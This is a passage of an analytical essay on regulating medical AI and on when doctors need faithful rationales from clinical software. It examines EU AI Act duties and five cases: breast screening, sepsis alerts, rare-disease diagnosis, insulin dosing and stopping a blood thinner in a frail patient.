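In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint, nonbinding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators want developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The phrase "when available" allows for devices that have no logic anyone can explain. The regulators describe logic as how the device reached a result or the basis for a decision, so they too leave open whether doctors need the actual causes or only supporting evidence. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new British rules for AI in healthcare.

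The EU generally treats software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that doctors can review. Most of this software needs approval from an independent assessor. AI that needs this approval also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which adds further duties.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". This suggests that a system can comply without explaining individual outputs, although how much transparency is enough is still debatable.

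Article 13 gives more reason to avoid unfaithful rationales than to require faithful ones. A doctor can interpret a 10% risk estimate if she knows how the developers tested the model, but not if a false rationale misleads her about which factors the estimate accounts for.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings suggest that awareness alone is a weak remedy. Article 14 would help patients more if regulators asked developers to show that doctors actually override wrong advice.

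None of these AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus postpones them to 2 August 2028, eight months after the new date for systems such as those that triage emergency patients. They may never apply directly, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where requirements like those in Articles 13 and 14 would take effect only through later rules under device law.

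## The view that it depends on the decision, tested on five clinical cases

American regulators already treat software for urgent decisions differently from software that a doctor has time to review. Some writers think the need for a rationale should also depend on the decision. Robbins asks whether a decision needs an explanation, Chan asks whether the doctor can confirm the advice independently, and Rueda and colleagues ask whether anything matters besides the outcome.

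The following four questions combine these arguments with London's demand for validation and the problem of double counting. None of these writers proposed the whole list, and nobody has tested whether using it improves care.

1. Can something other than the rationale confirm the advice before it does harm? If a blood test will settle the matter tomorrow, the doctor only needs a good enough reason to order the test.
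2. Have researchers validated the output on enough similar patients whose outcomes they know? If so, a calibrated output may be enough.
3. Does the doctor need to know whether the software counted a particular fact? If a list of inputs doesn't tell her, she needs a faithful account of how the software treated that fact.
4. Does the advice rest on a value judgment, or does someone owe the patient a justification? The patient then needs to know the value judgment, and the real basis of any decision he has a right to contest.

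The table gives short answers for five cases.

| | Confirmed before harm? | Validated? | Must know if a fact counted? | Value judgment or duty to justify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammogram | Recalls yes, all-clears no | Yes | Rarely | Set for everyone by the programme |
| Sepsis alert | Yes, if it fires | Varies by hospital | Sometimes | Little |
| Rare diagnosis | Yes, by a test | Weakly | No | Little |
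| Insulin dose | Small errors only | Quick to check | Sometimes | Little |
| Stopping a blood thinner | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Screening mammograms

The evidence for AI in breast screening is some of the best for any medical AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

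The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
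| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. If the software sends a woman for more tests, further images and perhaps a biopsy will show whether she has cancer before anyone treats her. No further tests follow an all-clear, so its safety has to be judged by the rate of interval cancers, which was not appreciably higher with AI in the trial.

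The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. The share of cancers found at screening can't show which, because finding harmless cancers raises it too. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

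A rationale would add little here and might do harm. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes 46 interval cancers from a different screening study. The software had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. In those 11 women, a radiologist who looked only at the marked spot would have seen nothing wrong and might have dismissed a justified warning. Screening had missed all 46 cancers, so they were unusually difficult, but they suggest that a high score is a reason to search the whole image.

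*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations directly. Radiologists classified 15 pairs of mammograms with AI suggestions, 27% of which were deliberately wrong. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a heat map, and others saw a heat map and a list of features such as the shape and margin of a lump. Radiologists tended to follow wrong suggestions whichever version they saw. However, a senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, so the experiment did not test faithful ones.

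A well-validated output is therefore enough for this decision. The score from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, and the trial validated the whole procedure, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A programme that let the software clear women without a radiologist would need new evidence.

MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, so a programme that updated to a newer version might get different results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 93.5% for version 2.1. Version 2.1 seems better, but it would send different women's mammograms to a second radiologist, and MASAI did not test it.

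### Sepsis alerts

Epic's first sepsis model performed much better in some hospitals than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, as with the troponin test.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at every site.

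To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert to catch 60% of patients with sepsis. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The alert would catch about 25 of them and miss 16. It would also fire for about 163 patients without sepsis, so only 13% of alerts would be right.

That may be good enough for an alert that asks a nurse to look at a patient. She can examine him within minutes, and the doctor can order blood tests before deciding on treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so a few unnecessary examinations are acceptable. But staff who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

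When the alert doesn't fire, nothing prompts anyone to check. In the Michigan example, 16 of the 812 patients without an alert (2%) have sepsis, compared with 4% of all patients, so the absence of an alert is only modestly reassuring. If doctors used a low score to decide who could wait, as they did with the woman taking a beta-blocker, they would need evidence that the model was safe for that purpose.

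Each hospital also needs its own validation. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 25 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. Even a local test can make the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so their count left out anyone whose sepsis nobody recognised.

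Accurate alerts help only if they change what staff do. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed four studies of sepsis alerts in use. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients.

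The evidence that alerts reduce deaths is weaker. In one study, deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced an alert called COMPOSER, but other changes in care could have contributed. In another, patients did better if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, but clinicians may have confirmed it sooner when the diagnosis was clear or the ward was well staffed, and either could explain part of the difference. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports 14% fewer hospital deaths, in relative terms, among patients flagged by an alert, but doesn't state whether the alert uses AI.

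A locally validated score and a list of inputs should be enough for an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside. The list matters because the new model still uses the medicines a patient has received, so an alert that follows a dose of antibiotics may reflect what the doctor already suspects. If software started treatment by itself, the hospital would need much stronger evidence about outcomes, and a rationale could not replace that evidence.

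### Rare diagnoses that a test can confirm

There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and patients wait an average of four to eight years for the right diagnosis, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Most doctors have never seen most of these diseases, so a language model could help just by mentioning one they hadn't considered.

Suppose a 35-year-old man has had burning pain in his hands and feet since childhood. He hardly sweats, and his doctor has now found protein in his urine. A language model suggests Fabry disease, an inherited disorder in which fatty substances build up in the body because an enzyme doesn't work properly. A blood test can measure the enzyme, and a genetic test can confirm the diagnosis.

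The doctor doesn't need to know why the model suggested Fabry disease. It may have combined the three symptoms, or used an old note in which a specialist proposed the enzyme test and nobody followed it up. The test result will be just as informative in both cases.

She does need a checkable argument that the test is worth doing, partly because, as with the retinopathy referrals, a positive result means less when the disease is unlikely. Suppose the test detects every case but is also positive in 1% of people without the disease. If 50 of 1,000 patients with symptoms like his have Fabry disease, about 84% of positive results will be right. If only one of 1,000 people whose only symptom is tiredness has it, about 9% of positive results will be right.

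A fairly low success rate is also tolerable when suggestions can be confirmed. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, the best of seven language models ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Newer models may do better, but even a suggestion that is probably wrong can be worth testing if the alternative is years without a diagnosis.

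A test can also help when a doctor is reluctant to accept good advice. Taj and colleagues describe a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the doctors evidently didn't make full use of it. A doctor who doubts the model about Fabry disease can order the test instead of deciding whether to trust the model.

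The answer would change if the test were dangerous, as a brain biopsy is, if treatment had to start before the result arrived, or if no good test existed. Even for Fabry disease, the enzyme level can be normal in women who have the condition, so a woman would need the genetic test. A negative result also rules out only the suggested disease, so it would not reveal a treatable one that the model failed to mention.

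### Insulin doses with frequent glucose readings

Suppose a hospital patient's blood glucose is 12 mmol/L, the target is 8, and each unit of insulin lowers his glucose by 2. The right dose is 2 units. If software recommends 3 units, his glucose will fall to 6, which is safe, and the next reading will show that he needs less insulin next time. A dose of 4 units would lower it to 4, roughly where low blood glucose becomes a concern. If the software recommends 20 units, he could be unconscious before anyone takes the next reading.

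Frequent readings therefore make small errors tolerable but don't protect him from large ones. The hospital should set a maximum dose in the software and require a doctor to approve anything above it, which would protect him more than an explanation of why the software chose 20.

Frequent readings also make the software unusually easy to validate. For each reading, it could predict a range with a 90% chance of containing the result. If 40 patients each have four readings a day, the hospital can compare 1,120 predictions with the results in a week. Readings from the same patient tend to be alike, so this is weaker evidence than readings from 1,120 separate patients, but it would soon reveal a badly calibrated model.

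The insulin system that He and colleagues studied has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. It shows doctors the recommended dose with the patient's test results and the past three days' glucose readings, insulin and other medicines. Doctors can also open a list of the ten most important factors. The study evaluated doses by how closely they matched specialists' choices, not by whether patients' glucose improved. The second question is more important, and the hospital's own readings could help answer it.

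A calibrated prediction with a dose limit is enough for most of these decisions. An explanation could help a junior doctor learn, but shuffled explanations reduced or reversed the benefit in the same study, so a hospital should test any explanation before adding it.

The doctor may still need a list of the software's inputs to see whether it uses planned meals. If it doesn't, and the patient has to skip lunch for a scan, the doctor should lower the dose herself. The answer would change if the patient went home and measured his glucose once a day, or if the software set a dose of long-acting insulin, because a mistake could then do harm for many hours before anyone noticed.

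### Stopping a blood thinner in a frail patient

An 88-year-old woman in a nursing home takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes because she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows stroke-causing clots to form in the heart. She weighs 45 kg, has dementia and has fallen three times this year. A language model reads her record and recommends stopping the drug because a fall could cause a serious bleed.

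No test can confirm this advice. If she stops and has a stroke eight months later, she might have had it anyway. If she has no stroke, that won't show that stopping was right, because most patients who stop don't have one within a year. So her doctor could follow bad advice for many patients without finding out.

The available studies also disagree. Mitchell, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and effectiveness of anticoagulation therapy in older people with atrial fibrillation*, followed 20,167 British patients aged 75 or over. Kempers, Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Discontinuation of Anticoagulants and Occurrence of Bleeding and Thromboembolic Events*, followed 18,145 Dutch patients with life-limiting conditions such as heart disease, hip fracture or cancer, most of whom had atrial fibrillation or a similar heart rhythm problem. The table gives events per 100 patients per year.

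| | On treatment | Off treatment |
|---|---|---|
| UK: strokes | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| UK: major bleeds | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Netherlands: clots in arteries, including strokes and heart attacks | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Netherlands: clots in veins | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Netherlands: bleeds | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Stopping looks like a bad mistake if she resembles the British patients, but makes little difference if she resembles the Dutch ones. Neither study, however, randomly assigned patients to stop. In the British data, bleeding inside the skull was less common on the drug (3.6 cases per 1,000 patients per year) than off it (6.0). A blood thinner is unlikely to prevent such bleeding, so the patients off treatment were probably sicker, although their rate is based on only 17 cases.

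Doctors' reasons for stopping can create this kind of difference. *Anticoagulation in Frail Older Adults with Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation* notes that doctors often stop the drug because they expect the patient to die soon. In the Dutch study, more than 80% of patients who died had continued treatment into their last month.

Results from trials in healthier patients also may not apply to frail ones. Newer blood thinners generally compare well with warfarin, but *Stroke Prevention With Oral Anticoagulants in High-Risk Atrial Fibrillation* describes a randomised trial in which frail patients who switched from warfarin to a newer drug bled more than those who stayed on warfarin.

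In *Deprescribing preventive medications in older adults*, Das, Shendage and colleagues (2026) combined 15 studies of stopping preventive drugs and concluded that stopping was not associated with worse outcomes. All three studies that looked only at blood thinners were observational. The combined estimate for heart attacks, strokes and similar events was compatible with anything from a 30% reduction to a 170% increase, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The lack of an association is therefore not evidence that stopping is safe.

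A randomised trial could settle the question, but its size would depend on which figures are right. If the British figures are right, the trial would need about 780 patients in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in strokes. If the Dutch figures are right, it would need more than 120,000 in each group to detect the difference in arterial clots.

The advice also contains a value judgment. Suppose a year of treatment would prevent two strokes and cause three serious bleeds among 100 patients like her. The drug does more good than harm if a bleed is half as bad as a stroke, but more harm than good if the two are equally bad. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which patients cared more about preventing strokes than their doctors did. She or her family should therefore know how strokes and bleeds are weighted in the recommendation, if that can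 be determined.

Finally, the doctor needs to know which facts the model used. The woman's record may include a note from last winter, when she had severe pneumonia, saying that staff should aim only to keep her comfortable. She has since recovered. If that note led the model to recommend stopping, her doctor should discount the recommendation, even if the model gives her weight and her falls as its reasons.

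This is the only one of the five cases where the doctor needs a faithful rationale to rely on the recommendation. The rationale would let her reject advice based on an outdated note. But it could not replace the missing evidence about patients like this one, so even a faithful rationale that cited only sensible reasons would not show that the advice was right.

### Can a checkable argument do the same work?

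Fok's argument about the maze suggests the objection that the doctor may not need a faithful rationale even here, because she can check the reasons for stopping. The woman weighs 45 kg, has fallen three times, and perhaps had a bleeding ulcer in the spring. If those facts are true and justify stopping, it doesn't matter what led the model to mention them.

This is right if the doctor would make the same decision after reading the same facts in an unsigned note. In that case, the model has helped her notice something, as a textbook might, and she has made the decision herself.

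But if the facts leave her undecided and she stops the drug because a model trained on a vast amount of medical writing recommends stopping, she is treating the recommendation as evidence. A good track record could justify that, as it does for mammograms, but this model has none for patients like hers. She therefore needs to know what produced the recommendation. The old note is poor evidence that stopping is best, however good the arguments the model wrote afterwards.

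Double counting is another exception, because a checkable argument can show that a man's calf is swollen but not whether a 10% estimate already accounts for the swelling.

The objection therefore greatly narrows the need for faithful rationales at the bedside, without removing it. Both a faithful rationale, which reports what the model used, and a checkable argument, which contains only what the model mentioned, can omit the kidney test that everyone forgot.

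### When a routine case becomes an exception

The other objection is that someone has to notice what kind of decision it is. A hospital may reasonably decide that insulin doses don't need a rationale. If a patient then starts taking steroids, which raise blood glucose, or stops eating, his dose may need one, but his doctor sees the same display as before.

Software can detect some of these exceptions. The COMPOSER sepsis alert uses conformal prediction to reject patients whose data differ too much from its training data. A simple version would score how unusual each patient's measurements are and make no prediction for a patient who scored higher than, say, 99% of earlier patients. Taj and colleagues report good results for COMPOSER as a whole, but they did not measure how much rejecting unfamiliar patients contributed.

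This method can only detect what the software measures. If the sepsis software did not use medicine lists, it would have had no basis for rejecting the woman taking a beta-blocker, whose heart rate looked ordinary.

A hospital can deal with known exceptions before they arise. It could withhold reassuring sepsis scores for patients on beta-blockers, or require a doctor to review an insulin dose whenever someone prescribes steroids. These rules don't depend on a tired person reading a rationale, but they cover only the exceptions someone has thought of.

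Staff also need to know when the software has made no prediction. Epic advises hospitals not to use the new sepsis model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that hour without an available blood count. A screen that showed no alert for both "low risk" and "no reliable score yet" would make these patients look safe.

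The objection shows that a hospital has to answer the four questions for each use and group of patients, rather than once for each product, and answer them again when either changes. It doesn't show that every routine recommendation should come with a faithful rationale, because most doctors would soon stop reading the rationales.

### What to do without a faithful rationale

When a doctor needs a faithful rationale and the software can't give one, she can look for another test, use a simpler model or decide without the AI's recommendation.

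Another test, if one exists, is usually the best option because it provides new evidence about the patient. The man with the swollen calf could have a leg ultrasound. If it shows a clot in one of the larger veins, he needs an anticoagulant, and his doctor no longer has to work out whether the 10% estimate accounted for the swelling. A normal scan would be less decisive, because he could still have a clot in his lung.

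A second language model is a poor substitute for another test because it would use the same record, and the same outdated note might lead it to the same error. Deleting the note and rerunning the first model several times would be more useful, although this could miss the note's influence if the same information appeared elsewhere in the record.

A simpler model can show exactly what it counted, and it need not be less accurate. On the 5,213 genetic cases, Exomiser, a conventional program that compares patients' symptoms with those of known diseases, ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, well ahead of the best language model. Sometimes the opaque model does better. In a Thai trial that Taj and colleagues describe, 68.4% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% with a conventional alert based on fixed rules, though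 the typical wait differed by only four minutes. A hospital with a strong need for a transparent alert might accept that loss, but it should weigh the loss first.

Doctors already have two simple scores for the woman with atrial fibrillation, CHA₂DS₂-VASc for the risk of stroke and HAS-BLED for the risk of bleeding. Her doctor can see that neither includes frailty, dementia or falls, and so can consider those without counting them twice. But, as with the Wells score, seeing how the points add up doesn't show that they are right for an 88-year-old who weighs 45 kg.

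The remaining option is to decide without the AI's recommendation, which leaves the decision open to the doctor's own biases. Mitchell and colleagues note that doctors often worry more about bleeding than about strokes, and are less likely to prescribe blood thinners to frail patients. If an AI had been shown to make this decision better than doctors do, refusing to use it would harm patients. Nobody has shown that for patients like this one, so her doctor would lose little by ignoring the recommendation.

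The doctor could still use the language model to search the record for previous bleeds, recent kidney tests and medicines that interact with the blood thinner, and to give the date and source of each. The model could also set out the arguments for continuing and for stopping. The doctor could check those facts and discuss them with the woman's family, without asking the model which choice is better.
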